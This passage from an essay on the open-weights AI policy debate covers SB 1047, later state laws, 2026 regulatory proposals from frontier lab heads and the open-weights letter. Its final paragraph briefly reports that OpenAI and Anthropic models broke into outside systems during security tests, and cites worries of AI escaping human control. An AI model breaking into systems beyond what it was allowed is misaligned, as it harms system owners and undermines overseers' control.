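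The argument for openness has changed more than the policy. Clegg defended Llama 2 partly by saying that such models were quite stupid, and LeCun thought human-like AI needed several breakthroughs. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. He can no longer argue that the models are weak, so he argues that concentrated power is dangerous, and finds it "inherently problematic" to claim that only extreme concentration is safe. The claim he criticizes is easy to reject, since a government could require tests before release without giving two or three firms control of AI.

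### Licensing did not arrive

LeCun had warned that governments would regulate open models "out of existence". In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

California came closer to a restriction that same year with a bill, SB 1047, that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. They would not have needed anyone's permission, but the state could have sued them if they broke these rules.

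Meta, Ng and LeCun opposed the bill, along with many start-up investors. Their best argument was that a developer who published weights would have stayed responsible for versions that other people had retrained, unless the retraining cost at least $10 million, and removing safeguards costs far less than that. The complaint about the duty to shut models down was weaker by the end, because legislators had amended the bill to limit that duty to copies the developer controlled.

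The closed companies did not behave as the capture theory predicts. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter to its sponsor, Scott Wiener, arguing that such rules should be federal, and Google also objected. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm. A believer in the theory could argue that OpenAI wanted a licence from a friendly federal agency rather than a lawsuit in California. That may be true, but it is a narrower accusation than LeCun's, and OpenAI still opposed a bill that its open rivals were calling a threat to their survival.

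Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. His reasoning was closer to Ng's view that governments should regulate uses than to a defence of open weights.

The states that have legislated since then chose milder duties:

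- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the trade publication The Paypers. The state has also opened a register of large developers.
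- Illinois has a similar law, signed in July 2026, and adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. New York's register resembles the weaker option in Altman's 2023 suggestion of "licensing or registration". An open developer can comply with all three laws, though it will miss some incidents because it can't see how people use its models. New York's revenue threshold exempts small developers but not Meta.

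The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, but Constantin points out that the exemption does not cover models the EU classes as a systemic risk. The most capable open models therefore have the same duties to document, assess and report as closed ones.

The closest thing to a licensing requirement came from Washington in the summer of 2026, and it applied to closed companies. The Trump administration twice restricted or delayed access to new models over fears about hacking, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Meanwhile, the administration was publicly resisting anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines.

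Open development did not shrink after the summit. OpenAI published weights again in 2025, and the gap between open and closed models narrowed to months. The strongest open models now come from China, so Meta claims the record only for the United States. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described as performing at frontier level.

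### The proposals and the letter of summer 2026

Kimi K3 arrived in the middle of a new round of the Bletchley argument, in which the participants had partly exchanged places.

In the five weeks up to mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating the most powerful models. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would test models before release, voluntarily at first, but its reviews could later become a condition for selling a model. Axios compared it to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went furthest, proposing a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could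 block releases from the day it opened. On 27 July he called for "mandatory safety testing".

An agency that can block releases is effectively a licensing authority. Anthropic had not asked for licences in 2023, so the objectors' old fear applies better to its present position than to its position then. Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Chips and distillation both help Chinese developers build open models. He did not support a blanket ban on open weights, but controls on distillation would protect Anthropic's product as well as the public.

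Axios reported renewed worry about regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. All three chief executives aimed their proposals at a small class of very powerful models, as Altman had in 2023. But open models have now reached that class or come close to it, so an exemption for models below the frontier protects fewer of them than it once did.

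Supporters of open weights replied with a letter dated 24 July. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted it, and Axios credits him with rallying Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Mozilla, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed later. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic was not one of them. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter.

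| Company | Position in 2023 | Position in July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Regulate uses, not models | Signed at the start |
| Microsoft | License powerful models and their data centres | Signed at the start and helped organise |
| OpenAI | License or register models above a threshold | Signed later; Altman wants international certification |
| Google | No dedicated AI regulator | Signed later; Hassabis wants a standards body |
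| Anthropic | Binding rules, without asking for licences | Did not sign; Amodei wants an agency that can block releases |

Microsoft's position changed the most. In 2023 it had proposed the scheme that would have been hardest to reconcile with publishing weights, but three years later it was organising the defence of open weights. Self-interest can explain both positions. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all run cloud services where customers can get Muse Spark Open, so they can make money from open models without training them. Several early members of the AI Alliance also signed, including Dell, AMD and Intel, which sell AI hardware.

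The wording made it easy for a closed company to join. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions", which leaves room for restrictions later. They do not mention licensing or oppose testing before release. They also recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper, specialised models for everything else. OpenAI could sign that while keeping its best models closed, because customers in such a market would still pay for them.

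The letter's position conflicts most clearly with Anthropic's on distillation. The signatories call it a legitimate, widely used technique, and want targeted legal remedies for theft instead of sweeping limits on its use.

The letter also had an immediate purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that it came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, although the letter does not mention China. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign models in a passage of his August essay quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, but he wanted the government to ease the limits on training data that American laboratories face, which would help Meta considerably.

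Some support for openness came from people with no commercial interest in it. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has campaigned to destroy Meta's business model, called Zuckerberg's essay self-serving and full of ridiculous claims, but said he was right about open source and the dangers of centralisation.

### What else changed

Later events are an imperfect test of the 2023 claims, including LeCun's. He warned that a few companies would control AI if the fear campaigns succeeded. Licensing never came, so the survival of open models can't show that he was wrong about the effects of licensing. He and his allies also campaigned against SB 1047, and may have helped prevent the outcome they predicted.

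The American election of November 2024 also changed the odds of regulation. A different result might have led to the federal AI regulator that senators of both parties had discussed.

No American licence would have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, so open models might have flourished even under the rules LeCun feared, but without American developers. Chinese models also gave American companies and politicians a patriotic reason to favour open weights, which has little to do with safety. OpenAI may have signed more for that reason than because it had changed its mind.

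The positions of 2026 also reveal little about motives in 2023, because the technology is different. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Axios reported. An executive who asks for an agency now may simply be more frightened than before. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories asked Washington to build international tools for deliberately slowing AI development if it began to escape human control. A slowdown would cost their employers a lot of money, so the request is hard to explain as a plan to protect their market. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the request.
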